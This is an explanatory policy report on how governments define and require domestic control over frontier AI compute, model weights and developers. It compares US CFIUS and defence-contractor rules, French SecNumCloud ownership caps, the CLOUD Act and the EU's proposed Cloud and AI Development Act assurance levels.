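# National control requirements for frontier AI compute, model weights and developers

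## What states want to control, and who holds it now

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies train them, nearly all headquartered in the United States or China. Most other countries access the models over the internet, on terms that a foreign company sets and a foreign government can change. Since 2023, governments have responded to this dependence in two ways. Some have proposed or adopted control requirements, which are binding rules that only owners or managers within the state, or within a named group of states, may hold an asset, run a company or supply a service. Others pay domestic firms to take part in building AI without setting rules on ownership.

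Both policies target compute (the computing power behind AI), model weights (the trained models themselves) and developers (the organisations that make the models). Getting hold of each is a very different task for a government.

### Compute, weights and developers

Compute means the specialised chips on which companies train and run AI models, and the data centres that house and power them. The chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each and demand exceeds supply, according to the *Topic Overview* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) uses a cluster of 100,000 chips as the standard unit of frontier compute this year, and estimates that it costs three to five billion dollars and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power. An installation of that size stays where it was built, and its grid connection alone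 makes it hard to hide.

*Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that governments can control compute much more easily than algorithms or know-how because compute is physical and has a narrow, specialised supply chain. The argument is stronger for finished data centres than for chips on their way to them. Epoch AI's running data collection, *Geopolitics of AI*, includes an estimate that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. One H100-equivalent matches the peak speed of one Nvidia H100 processor. The median estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of all the compute in China.

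Model weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model responds. They are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and enough compute can run the model. Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). At one byte per weight, the file would be 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive. Copying it costs next to nothing and leaves the original in place, so a theft may go unnoticed.

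Some developers keep their weights private and sell access, so the customer's software sends requests to the developer's servers and the customer never receives the weights. Others publish the weights, and these models are called open-weight. Woodward and Rogoyski distinguish between depending on a service that a foreign company operates and having a copy that a state can run under its own control. This difference matters a great deal to governments because the supplier can end the service, but nobody can recall the copy. However, the copy is useless without a large amount of compute to run it, and it becomes outdated as newer models appear.

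Secrecy does not fully protect private weights either. A rival can train a new model on the answers of an existing one, a technique called distillation, and reach comparable ability with a fraction of the compute. Egan notes a widespread belief that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, drew on OpenAI's know-how in a way like this for its R1 model. R1 matched OpenAI's o1 a little more than four months after o1 came out. The other route Egan mentions is informal talk at Silicon Valley parties.

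Developers are the companies and institutes that train frontier models, including their staff and know-how. Researchers can resign and emigrate, shareholders can sell, and a company can move its headquarters. Developers also often use compute that belongs to others. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI and Anthropic rent the vast majority of the compute they use, OpenAI mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. A government that took over either company would acquire its staff, weights and rental contracts, but not most of the chips it uses.

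The number of AI scholars moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, according to Stanford University's AI Index, as reported by The Next Web (2026). More than half of the world's top AI researchers earned their first degrees in China, and a growing number now stay there to work, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

### Location, ownership, operation and jurisdiction

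Politicians call all of this "sovereign AI", a phrase with no settled meaning. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of 185 national projects, counts any government-backed initiative that serves explicit national strategic interests and puts substantial public money into domestic compute, models or data. A project can meet that definition regardless of who controls the compute, models or data. Four separate questions help establish who does.

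Location is where the asset physically is. Ownership is who has title to the building, the chips, the weights or the company's shares. Operation is who runs the asset day to day, including who can install updates, read the logs and switch it off. Jurisdiction is whose law can compel the owner or the operator. This can be the law of a country other than the one where the machines are, since export-control officials can attach conditions to a chip or a model that still apply abroad.

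Different states can hold different kinds of control over the same data centre. In March 2026 Iranian drones attacked three Amazon Web Services sites in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, hitting two of them directly, according to *Who controls data controls the future* in The Korea Times. Gulf governments had to defend the sites, which stood on their soil, but an American company subject to American law owned and ran them. A Bahraini ministry that kept files at such a site in Bahrain would comply fully with a rule that data must stay in the country, but would have no say over who administers the servers. *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) makes the general point that such rules, known as data localisation, fix where data sit but do not stop a foreign firm from accessing and managing them.

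CNAS lists a department of Abu Dhabi's government as the owner of the emirate's Sovereign AI Cloud and Oracle, an American company, as its operator. The cloud is located in the Emirates and has more than 4,000 Nvidia chips and a budget of $3.54 billion. It is also subject to some American law. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on cooperation with China in return for a framework agreement on a much larger AI campus.

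Across whole economies, the parts of the AI supply chain that a country's companies hold can also differ from the parts located on its territory. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the supply chain into 137 elements and records which countries' firms and which countries' territory have a position in each. Swiss companies hold nine positions, and Swiss territory has one. Vietnamese companies hold one, while Vietnam's territory has four, including chip assembly and testing. A state can summon the directors of its own companies and inspect factories on its territory, but Liu and Turobov caution that neither connection by itself establishes government control.

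A dependent state (one that relies on foreign developers) may not have a favourable answer to any of the four questions for a model that customers reach over the internet. Jurisdiction then matters most, as it did when an American order of June 2026 led Anthropic to switch off two models for customers worldwide. Apertus, which Switzerland trained from scratch, is the opposite case. It performs below the frontier, but the Canton of Ticino adapted it to translate confidential documents, and CNAS found that the adapted model did this better than one of Meta's open-weight models. CNAS sees Apertus as an example of the trade-off behind many national models, which give up some capability for domestic control.

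### How concentrated the assets are

The United States and China hold about 90 per cent of the compute for frontier AI, according to CNAS and to Woodward and Rogoyski. The figure goes back to a May 2025 count by Epoch AI, which found that the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's clusters of GPUs (the type of chip that does most AI work) and China had 15 per cent.

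A newer estimate puts the combined share of the United States and China at 82 per cent. Epoch AI's figures, published on 27 October 2026 and based on customs records and production data, put 72 per cent of the AI compute acquired since 2022 in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips made in China. The drop from 90 per cent does not show that compute is spreading, because the older estimate compared known clusters and the newer one tracks chips across borders. Compute has recently been growing more concentrated. 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, reported for a Taiwanese news service that the American share of new compute reached 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number, nearly twice its share of computing power, because its companies rely on less powerful chips and American export controls restrict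 what they can buy.

Other measures show the same pattern. In *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, Vashistha (2026) objects that the rest of the world has little say in how AI develops. The essay cites an International Energy Agency estimate of data-centre electricity and a Carnegie Endowment study of where over 10,000 researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a major AI conference, work. Newsroom America's *TIME Essay Warns AI Race Leaves Most of the World Behind* (2026) summarises both.

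| Measure | United States | China | Both together | All other countries | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of GPU clusters, May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | about 90% | about 10% | Epoch AI |
| AI compute acquired, 2022 to June 2026 | 72% | about 10% | about 82% | about 18% | Epoch AI |
| Electricity use of data centres, 2024 | – | – | about 70% | about 30% | Newsroom America |
| Employers of NeurIPS authors, 2025 | – | – | about 75% | about 25% | Newsroom America |

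Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Meta, owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. It counts all five as hyperscalers, a term that mainly refers to very large cloud companies, although Meta has no cloud division and does not rent out computing power as the other four do. Their share is close to the 72 per cent of compute located in the United States only by coincidence. The hyperscalers commonly build in other countries too, and other American companies also own chips, so American owners, and therefore American law, control more of the world's compute than is located in the United States.

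The United States does not make most of the AI chips it holds. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. China's difficulty is scale. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Models are even more concentrated. All fifty of the top-ranked foundation models came from the United States and China when Woodward and Rogoyski wrote, and CNAS found that "virtually all" did when it checked a public leaderboard on 30 July 2026. The gap between the two countries is modest. The best American model was 2.7 per cent ahead in March 2026, according to MeriTalk's report on the Stanford index, and the lead had changed hands several times since early 2025. 80,000 Hours puts the best Chinese models about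 six and a half months behind across dozens of tests. That figure is more useful to a government that wants to know how soon a given capability will appear elsewhere. CNAS judges that every national model trained from scratch outside the two countries lags far behind.

China and the United States both produce frontier models, but most Chinese developers publish the weights of their best models, while the leading American developers mostly keep theirs private. China therefore gives up much of its exclusive possession of the models it produces. A state with enough compute can run a model some months behind the best on its own servers.

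### The choice open to governments

A government that finds this concentration unacceptable can require domestic control of compute, weights or developers. It can instead pay domestic firms to participate, often through a conditional subsidy, which is public money, computing time or purchase commitments with conditions on ownership, location or use. It can do both, for example by reserving subsidies for companies that pass a control test (the legal criteria for deciding who controls a company). Or it can do neither and buy what it needs on the open market.

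Supporters of control requirements argue that only a domestic owner and operator can keep a service running when a foreign government orders it shut down. Opponents reply that these rules exclude the suppliers with the best technology. Singh and Sengupta warn that banning foreign cloud companies can damage innovation and digital trade, especially in smaller economies.

The argument for state funding is that it builds skills, spare capacity and models in neglected languages without driving foreign firms away. But it may also create a new dependence. CNAS judges that a national data centre full of American chips only moves a country's exposure from one layer of American technology to another.

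Advocates of combining the two approaches want to ensure that a firm built with public money does not pass into foreign hands, while critics object that this option spends the most on the smallest pool of candidates. Others would do neither because of the expense. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the cost of a frontier training run has grown 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and conclude that a state starting from nothing would waste scarce money in the attempt. But if a country does neither, its access will still depend on decisions by foreign companies and governments.

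Singh and Sengupta treat the choice as one of degree and put it into a formula. A government sets its openness to foreign technology, O, somewhere between 0 (complete self-reliance) and 1 (full integration). The benefits of openness grow as g·ln(1 + kO), so each further step brings less than the one before, and the exposure grows in a straight line, as pO. If the government gives sovereignty a weight of α against openness, and λ measures how much it minds the risk, welfare is highest where the last step of openness adds as much benefit as risk:

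O* = (1 − α)g / (λp) − 1/k

A government that fears a cut-off more (a higher λ) should open less, and one with more to gain from foreign systems (a higher g) should open more. If the result is below 0, the best value is 0, and if it is above 1, the best value is 1. The model suits subsidies better than rules because a country's sovereignty rises only with public spending on data, compute, models and local norms. A control requirement can therefore enter only indirectly, as a lower value of O. A single value for openness also cannot describe the Abu Dhabi cloud, where the emirate has the site and the title and an American company runs the machines.

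## How the law decides who controls a company or a service

A government that requires domestic control has to define control in a way that works even when one party owns a service and another operates it, as in the Abu Dhabi cloud. Some tests depend on who has the power to make decisions, and others on percentages of shares or votes. American rules for defence contractors have the narrower purpose of protecting secrets, and they let foreign owners keep their stakes if they give up enough influence. Foreign jurisdiction is a separate matter, since a firm can pass every ownership test and still have to obey a foreign warrant.

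### The power to decide important matters

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal departments, reviews foreign purchases of American businesses. Much of its authority depends on whether a deal gives a foreign person control. A finding of control lets the committee review the deal, and the review can end in conditions or a blocked takeover. *§ 800.208 Control*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), defines control as the power to "determine, direct, or decide important matters" affecting a company, directly or indirectly, "whether or not exercised".

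The regulation sets no minimum shareholding. A majority of the votes can give an investor control, but so can a dominant minority, board seats, proxy votes, a contract, an informal understanding between investors, or a special share such as a golden share. The regulation lists ten important matters over which an investor's power can amount to control, and similar matters count too. Several bear directly on an AI developer: transferring its main tangible or intangible assets, closing or moving its research facilities, approving its budget, signing or ending significant contracts, setting the rules for its secret technical information, and dismissing executives or staff with access to sensitive technology. Model weights are surely among a developer's main intangible assets. An investor who could veto their sale, or decide how the company guards them, would probably have control even with a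 very small holding.

Because the definition of control includes unexercised power, a buyer can have control even if it promises restraint. In an official example on CustomsMobile, a website that reprints federal regulations, a foreign company buys an American one and plans to keep all its American directors. The buyer still has control because it could replace them. An investor that permanently gives up such power is treated differently. In an eCFR example, a foreign company owns 20 per cent of a business but does not count as a controller, because it has signed an irrevocable agreement that completely prevents it from controlling the business.

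The size of the holding hardly matters in the other examples. A holder with 7 per cent has control if it can terminate the company's significant contracts, and a holder with 9 per cent has control if it can veto the dismissal of senior executives. A holder with 13 per cent and one of seven board seats does not have control if its only other rights are standard minority protections, such as blocking the sale of substantially all the company's assets, blocking contracts with the majority investors, and buying new shares to avoid dilution. These rights protect its investment from the other owners without letting it run the company.

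Control can also belong to someone who holds almost none of the capital, or to several parties at once. For example, two partners in a limited partnership might each hold 49 per cent of the capital and the general partner 2 per cent. If the general partner makes all the important decisions, it alone has control. If the two large partners can also veto major investments and choose the partnership's representatives on company boards, all three have control.

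Under this approach, an investor cannot escape review just by staying under a threshold. However, the committee decides case by case whether a minority right outside the standard list amounts to control, so an investor with unusual contract terms can only estimate the answer. The American rules do use a fixed number for some purposes. Under eCFR's *§ 800.244 Substantial interest*, a foreign person has a substantial interest in an American business if they hold at least 25 per cent of the votes, directly or indirectly. That figure helps determine which investments with foreign government backing the parties must report in advance, but not who has control.

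### Percentage limits on capital and votes

France sets fixed limits on non-EU ownership for its SecNumCloud label, which the national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, awards to cloud services. The label is voluntary, but it shows that a service meets a recommendation in the state's guidance on its own use of cloud computing. Section 19.6 of ANSSI's *Prestataires de services d’informatique en nuage (SecNumCloud)* (2022) requires the provider's registered office, central administration and main establishment to be in an EU member state. No single holder based outside the EU may have more than 24 per cent of the capital or of the votes, and all such holders together may have no more than 39 per cent of either. Indirect holdings count towards these limits. Non-EU holders, alone or together, may not have a veto under a contract or the company's articles, or appoint a majority of its board.

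The joint limit on non-EU holders is just below a threshold in French company law, which presumes that a shareholder with more than 40 per cent of the votes has control if nobody else has more. Even if all the non-EU holders voted together, they would therefore not be presumed to have control.

The 39 per cent cap does not limit total foreign ownership of a listed company. For shares that trade on a regulated market, ANSSI counts only the non-EU holders who have declared their stakes under the French Commercial Code, where the duty to declare starts at 5 per cent. Twenty American funds with 3 per cent each could therefore own 60 per cent of a listed provider, and none of their shares would count towards the cap. The exception makes the rule workable, since a listed company cannot track every small shareholder from day to day, and scattered holders rarely act together.

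A cap on foreign ownership is easy to check, and an investor can tell in advance whether a purchase would make the company lose its label. But a cap is crude, because a foreign pension fund with 30 per cent and no wish to interfere breaks the limit, while a 10 per cent holder with great informal influence does not.

### One share register, two answers

The effect of a cap depends on whether it counts shares or votes. In a hypothetical developer with 100 shares, the founders hold eight shares that carry ten votes each, and every other share carries one vote.

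| Holder | Shares | Votes | Share of capital | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders (domestic) | 8 | 80 | 8% | 46.5% |
| Foreign state fund | 20 | 20 | 20% | 11.6% |
| Foreign cloud company | 27 | 27 | 27% | 15.7% |
| Domestic investors | 45 | 45 | 45% | 26.2% |
| Total | 100 | 172 | 100% | 100% |
| Both foreign holders | 47 | 47 | 47% | 27.3% |

The firm exceeds both limits of a 24/39 cap on capital, because the cloud company alone holds 27 per cent and the two foreign holders together hold 47 per cent. It is well within the same cap on votes. ANSSI applies the limits to both capital and votes, so this firm could not get the French label if it sold its model as a cloud service.

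Whether votes or capital is the better measure depends on what a government fears. If it fears that foreigners will outvote the founders, votes are the right measure, and the founders are hard to outvote with 46.5 per cent. Capital matters if the fear is financial pressure, because shareholders who supplied nearly half the money can refuse to pay for the next training run.

Foreign holders' share of the votes can also rise without any foreign purchase. Many companies' articles convert founders' shares into ordinary shares when the founders sell them. If the founders sold six of their eight shares to domestic investors under such a clause, the firm would have 118 votes in all, and the foreign holders would have 39.8 per cent of them, which would break the cap.

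Foreign holders can also have blocking power while staying under a vote cap. If the articles require three-quarters of the votes for a merger, the two foreign holders can block it together but not alone. Under the CFIUS definition, control would depend on whether they cooperate. In the official examples, five foreign investors with 10 per cent each have control if they have an informal arrangement to vote as a block, but not without one. The committee also considers whether a single foreign government controls the investors, which would matter here if the state behind the fund also controlled the cloud company.

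Neither version of the cap covers the cloud company's contract to supply most of the developer's compute. The developer could not train its next model without that contract, and would depend on it just as much if the cloud company owned no shares. The CFIUS definition comes closer, because it allows a contract to confer control. But the 7 per cent holder had control because it had the right to end the developer's contracts with other companies, which is different from a supplier's right to end its own contract. The case for control would be stronger if the developer needed the cloud company's permission to buy compute elsewhere.

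### Foreign influence over defence contractors

American companies that handle classified information face a separate test under federal regulations for foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). A company is under FOCI when a foreign interest has the power to direct or decide matters in its management or operations in a way that could expose classified information or harm performance of a classified contract. Power that a foreign government could use in the future also counts.

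Security officials weigh several factors together, including the record of espionage against American targets, the company's record of unauthorised technology transfers, the sensitivity of the information, any ownership by a foreign government, and the size of the foreign holding, traced through every parent company to the ultimate one. The company must disclose its foreign ties on a standard form. If it enters negotiations over a foreign takeover, it must tell the officials and submit a plan for limiting the buyer's influence.

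When officials find FOCI, they usually negotiate with the company. The company cannot obtain clearance until measures are in place, but the regulation's stated aim is to allow foreign investment where security permits. If the influence comes from something other than shares, officials can ask the company to change or end loans and contracts with foreign parties, reduce its foreign income, or show that it can survive financially on its own. The invented developer's compute contract would fall into this category. If the influence comes from shares, the remedies become stricter as the owner's power increases.

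| Remedy | Position of the foreign owner | What the company or owner must accept |
|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | Too few votes to elect a director | The board names the shareholder and certifies every year that it has no access to classified information |
| Security control agreement | No control, but a right to a board seat | At least one cleared US citizen joins the board as an outside director |
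| Special security agreement | Effective ownership or control | The owner keeps a voice on the board but no majority; access to the most sensitive secrets generally needs a finding that it is consistent with national security |
| Voting trust or proxy agreement | Effective ownership or control | Cleared US citizens, approved by the government, cast the foreign owner's votes |

*Mitigation Agreements*, published by the Pentagon's Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), illustrates the mildest remedy, a board resolution, with a British citizen who owns 10 per cent of the voting stock and cannot appoint a director. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, a publication for compliance professionals, mitigation may become necessary at 5 per cent, and a veto over board decisions calls for more than the usual minority remedies. If the hypothetical developer were American and sought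 classified work, a board resolution might be enough for the state fund, assuming the fund could not elect a director. The cloud company would need at least a security control agreement if it had a board seat.

Under a voting trust, the foreign owner transfers legal title to its shares to trustees, while under a proxy agreement it transfers only the votes. In both cases the trustees or proxy holders join the board and manage the owner's interest independently. They must be US citizens living in the United States, with no previous involvement with the company or the owner. The owner still receives the economic benefit and may keep the right to approve certain decisions, such as mergers, sales of a substantial part of the assets, or bankruptcy. The company can then compete for classified contracts without any FOCI restriction on its access to classified information.

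Mergers are also on the CFIUS list of important matters, so CFIUS could find that a foreign owner under a proxy agreement still has control, even though security officials regard the company as safely insulated. The two findings are compatible because CFIUS is deciding whether it may examine a purchase, while the security agency is deciding whether the owner can access secrets.

### Legal reach as a separate channel

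The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires companies under US jurisdiction that provide electronic communication or remote computing services to preserve, back up or disclose customers' data in their "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is stored inside or outside the United States. Authorities still need the warrant or other legal order that US law requires.

According to the Justice Department, the CLOUD Act only restored the practice from before 2016, when an appeals court ruled for Microsoft in a dispute over emails stored in Ireland. The department says that the Act gave law enforcement no new authority to acquire data and did not change which companies are under American jurisdiction. It adds that many other countries follow the same principle, and that the Budapest Cybercrime Convention requires its members to have such a power. These points weaken the charge that the American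 law is exceptional, but they do not help a foreign ministry that wants to keep its files out of reach of American courts, because the largest cloud companies are American.

*Defining the Scope of Possession Custody or Control* (Swire, 2020) explains that "possession, custody, or control" replaced location as the deciding factor. The law defines the phrase only loosely. An American company that runs its own data centre abroad clearly controls the data there. It is harder to say whether an American parent controls data held by a European subsidiary whose staff alone have the passwords and encryption keys. A European-owned provider may also come under US jurisdiction if it has an American office or enough American business.

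The invented developer's supply contract matters far more than who owns its shares. Suppose the cloud company is American. Its 27 per cent stake probably would not give it control over the developer's customer data, but its servers hold that data, and perhaps the model weights too. An American court could order the cloud company to hand over customer data even if domestic investors owned every share in the developer. The Act covers only the preservation and disclosure of data. Withdrawing a service (revocation) requires other powers, such as those behind the June 2026 order that affected Anthropic.

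ANSSI lists its ownership caps under protection against non-European law, so French officials are using ownership partly as a stand-in for jurisdiction, though the two do not always match. A French-owned provider with a large American business meets the caps but may have to answer to American courts. A passive American fund that owns 30 per cent of a purely French provider breaches them, even though its stake gives no court a clear way to obtain the data. ANSSI partly makes up for this by requiring providers to give customers, on request, the information they need to judge the risk from non-EU law.

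### How firms avoid the tests, and what regulators do

A test that counts only votes or only capital does not work for dual-class shares, like those of the invented developer's founders. If the nationalities were reversed, foreign founders with ten votes per share would have 8 per cent of the capital and 46.5 per cent of the votes, so they would meet a cap on capital alone. ANSSI deals with this by capping both. CFIUS can look beyond share classes to each holder's powers.

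Holding companies can also make foreign ownership harder to measure. Suppose the foreign cloud company moves its 27 shares into a domestic holding company, keeps 51 per cent of that company and sells the rest to a local partner. Multiplying the two percentages gives the cloud company 13.8 per cent of the developer's capital and reduces total foreign capital to 33.8 per cent. The developer then meets the French caps on paper, although the cloud company can still direct the votes of all 27 shares. If an official instead attributes all of the holding company's shares to the cloud company, its share is again 27 per cent and the foreign total 47 per cent. ANSSI's clause covers indirect holdings but does not specify which calculation to use.

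Regulators increasingly trace the whole chain of ownership. Since May 2024 the Department of Defense (2024) has had a procedure for assessing the beneficial owners of certain contractors, meaning the people or companies ultimately behind the registered shareholders. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), a proposed regulation that would grade cloud services at four assurance levels, adopts the EU defence fund rules' definition of control as the ability to exercise decisive influence over a company directly or through intermediaries. Its annexes would require auditors to chart every layer of ownership above a provider and identify holders with at least 5 per cent of its capital or votes. Shareholders with a voting agreement would count together, so they could not avoid the threshold by splitting a stake. Auditors would also check the majorities needed for strategic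 decisions, which would show whether foreign holders could jointly block a merger.

Under a licence, a foreign firm can provide the technology for a service without holding shares in the domestic company that owns and runs it. The law firm William Fry considers a joint venture with a European partner the realistic route for an American cloud provider under the stricter EU levels, and cites S3NS, a subsidiary of the French defence company Thales that works with Google. S3NS is French under ownership tests, but its service could still depend on software that it cannot maintain.

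ANSSI sets conditions on a provider's suppliers. Non-EU suppliers must have no technical means of obtaining customers' data or technical records that contain information about customers. Suppliers that don't hold the SecNumCloud label must also guarantee that the provider can keep its service running, either with its own skills or with help available from at least two other companies. At the strictest EU level, auditors would also have to establish that no foreign company controls the software's design, maintenance or future development.

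Supply contracts are the hardest to judge, because nearly every company depends on suppliers. Under the Commission's annexes, commercial links are a source of control when they last a very long time and give as much power over management and resources as owning shares would. Their example is a very important long-term supply agreement "coupled with structural links". The invented cloud company, with its 27 per cent stake and compute contract, would be a natural candidate. A supplier with no shares would fit that description less easily, but auditors would also have to examine whether the provider depends on anyone financially so much that it could be forced to make concessions in strategic areas.

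A provider can change its arrangements after it passes, so ANSSI's rules require it to tell customers within a month about any legal, organisational or technical change that could affect compliance with the ownership and supplier conditions. ANSSI (2025) awarded one provider the label for three years, on condition that it kept its commitments. The Commission proposes annual reviews and would let auditors withdraw their approval if a provider gave misleading evidence. The provider would choose and pay the auditor, though the fee could not depend on the result. Some links would still be hard to find, and a provider could submit a declaration from its own management board as evidence that no other means of foreign control exists.

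## Requirements on compute: who may own and run the data centres

A government can restrict who owns the data centres on its territory, or it can let anyone build them and restrict whose services its own offices buy. The European Commission has chosen to restrict purchases. Its proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, published on 3 June 2026, would specify which of its four assurance levels for cloud services public bodies need for each kind of work.

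Amazon, Microsoft and Google have more than 70 per cent of the European cloud market, according to Brussels Signal's *EU moves to lock US tech giants out of sensitive cloud market* (2026). According to the European Commission, EU providers' share fell from 29 per cent in 2017 to 15 per cent in 2022 and has not recovered since. The Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026) estimates that cloud and data infrastructure has grown by about 35 per cent a year worldwide since 2016. If Europe grew at that rate, EU providers' sales more than doubled between 2017 and 2022 while their share roughly halved, because American companies won most of the new business.

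Brussels Signal quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technological sovereignty: "We want to be sure nobody has a kill switch." Mondaq's *EU's data sovereignty response to US AI bans* points out that the suspension of Anthropic's models, nine days after she presented the plans, gave them a prominence that no policy paper could have created. The draft covers services like Anthropic's only in part. A ministry that uses a chatbot over the internet would be buying a cloud service, but the assurance levels would apply only to its delivery, because the definition leaves out the AI system and the underlying model. An American model could therefore apparently run on a service with a high assurance level if its developer let a European company host it.

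The Act is still a proposal, and the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have an equal say over it. *Cloud and AI development act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, listed it as legislation in progress on 18 November 2026. In December 2025 the Council had asked for common criteria for sovereign cloud services, and its concern about the reach of foreign laws centred on highly critical uses. The Commission's draft goes further and sets a minimum for every public body. The law firm Covington, on its blog Inside Global Tech, expects the levels to be one of the main disputes between the Parliament and the Council.

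### The four assurance levels

The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) set out the criteria. To qualify for a level, a service must also meet every criterion of the levels below it.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control from outside the EU | Allowed, if no law at home requires early reports of software flaws | Allowed, if the provider proves that it cannot lead to data access, disruption or foreign sanctions | Not allowed, except from a recognised third country | Not allowed |
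| Base | Provider in the EU | Provider and subcontractors in the EU | As level 2 | As level 2 |
| Equipment and staff | Equipment in the EU | Equipment and staff in the EU; EU citizens available on request | Equipment in the EU; all staff EU citizens | As level 3 |
| Customer data | In the EU, unless the customer asks otherwise | As level 1 | As level 1 | Sensitive data in the EU without exception |
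| Technical support | May come from outside the EU, with safeguards | Only from within the EU | Only from within the EU, by EU residents and firms free of non-EU control | As level 3 |
| Non-EU software | No separate rule | Code audits, blocks on remote interference, a migration plan | As level 2 | No non-EU control over design, maintenance or development |
| Cybersecurity | State-of-the-art standards | "Substantial" certificate | "Substantial" certificate | "High" certificate |

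Level 1 mainly restricts location, and an American company can meet it through an EU subsidiary with European servers. A foreign-owned provider must also guarantee, with independent evidence, that its home country does not demand reports of software flaws before anyone has exploited them, because a government that knew of such a flaw could use it to break into the service.

A foreign-owned provider can also reach level 2, but it must prove much more. The annexes suggest that auditors look for evidence that the provider is "unable to comply, legally, technically and operationally" with a foreign demand for data or an order to disrupt the service. Engineers can meet much of the technical requirement, for example by leaving the encryption keys with the customer and giving only staff in Europe access to the machines. The legal requirement is harder for an American subsidiary, because it is exposed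 to the CLOUD Act and its parent can usually replace directors who refuse instructions. The European Commission states that the "sovereign" versions cloud companies sell in Europe do not solve the problem of foreign laws. If auditors agree, few American services will reach level 2. However, the annexes' list of evidence is only indicative, so an auditor could accept less.

From level 2 upwards, data generated by using the service may not be used to train AI systems operated by a non-EU company. Open Future's *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), a report by Zuzanna Warso and Kristina Irion, finds gaps in this rule, which does not explicitly cover all customer data or expressly stop a provider from training its own systems on customer data within the EU.

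At level 3, EU owners must control both the provider and the subcontractors involved in the service. All staff involved must be EU citizens, so an engineer who lives in Munich but is an Indian citizen could not work on it. The provider can keep using foreign software if it has a tested plan for replacing it. The European Commission notes that joint ventures between EU and non-EU companies can qualify, apparently at this level, which would suit arrangements like the one between Thales and Google.

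Level 4 requires that no foreign company or state can materially influence a component's technical development, maintenance priorities, security fixes or long-term survival. A European provider that runs its cloud on licensed American software would fail. Open-source software is harder to judge, because anyone may copy and change it, but the engineers who maintain it may mostly work for one American company. An auditor would have to decide whether the provider could realistically take over the maintenance itself.

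### Owners from recognised countries

The exception at level 3 is in Article 18. The Commission could recognise a country outside the EU if it meets all of these conditions:

- The EU has formally decided that the country protects personal data adequately.
- The country has no power over the provider that would conflict with EU rules on access to non-personal data.
- It cannot force the provider to degrade or interrupt a service, or to apply sanctions that have no basis in EU or member-state law.
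- It does not impede the supply of state-of-the-art technology.
- Its own cloud market is open to EU providers.
- EU providers have equivalent access to its public cloud contracts.

Recognition would only make the provider eligible for an audit. The provider would still have to supply the same proof about foreign interference that level 2 requires.

The United States would struggle to meet the second, third and fourth conditions while the CLOUD Act and its export controls remain in force. Virkkunen conceded, according to Brussels Signal, that American companies would find the highest levels hard to reach because of the CLOUD Act. The condition on sanctions could also exclude closer partners. Most countries can order their own companies to obey national sanctions, which do not always match the EU's. On a strict reading, a single British sanctions law that goes further than the EU's would disqualify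 the United Kingdom. The Commission discussed its options with Britain, Japan and Switzerland while preparing the draft, but the draft names no country that would qualify.

Open Future warns that the Commission could recognise a country after the Act has passed, and that concentrating powers in the Commission exposes it to geopolitical pressure. A trading partner could, for example, make recognition part of a tariff negotiation. Warso and Irion recommend a public consultation and a published assessment of each condition. The draft would require the Commission to publish only a list of recognised countries and of those that no longer qualify, although the Commission would have to submit each decision to a committee of member-state representatives.

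The American rules for defence contractors are more flexible about foreign owners, and a proxy agreement lets even a company with a foreign majority owner handle secrets. Under the EU draft, such an agreement would help at level 3 only if it removed the owner's control altogether or if the Commission had recognised the owner's country. The American approach keeps foreign capital available but requires officials to monitor every agreement. The EU approach would be simpler to apply but would exclude some companies whose foreign owners would have accepted strict limits.

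### From risk assessment to contract

Within a year of the Act's entry into force, and every two years after that, each member state would have to assess which public activities contribute to "the preservation of public order". The assessment would cover defence, policing, justice, border control and listed sectors including health, energy and transport, so it would include public hospitals that keep patient records in the cloud. For each activity that contributes to public order, the state would consider how sensitive the data are, what would happen if a foreign government obtained them, and what effect an interruption would have. It would then choose level 2, 3 or 4. All other public activities would fall under level 1.

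The Commission would set the method and receive the results within three months. If it thought the level for hospitals was inappropriate, it could impose another. Inside Global Tech still expects that states could apply the levels quite differently, and that public bodies may delay moving to the cloud until they know which level they need.

About 70 per cent of public-sector activities would fall under level 1, according to Open Future. Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* puts the most critical tier, which includes defence, at roughly 1 per cent. If both figures count the same thing, levels 2 and 3 would share the remaining 29 per cent, approximately. The split between them decides how much work a foreign-owned company could still compete for.

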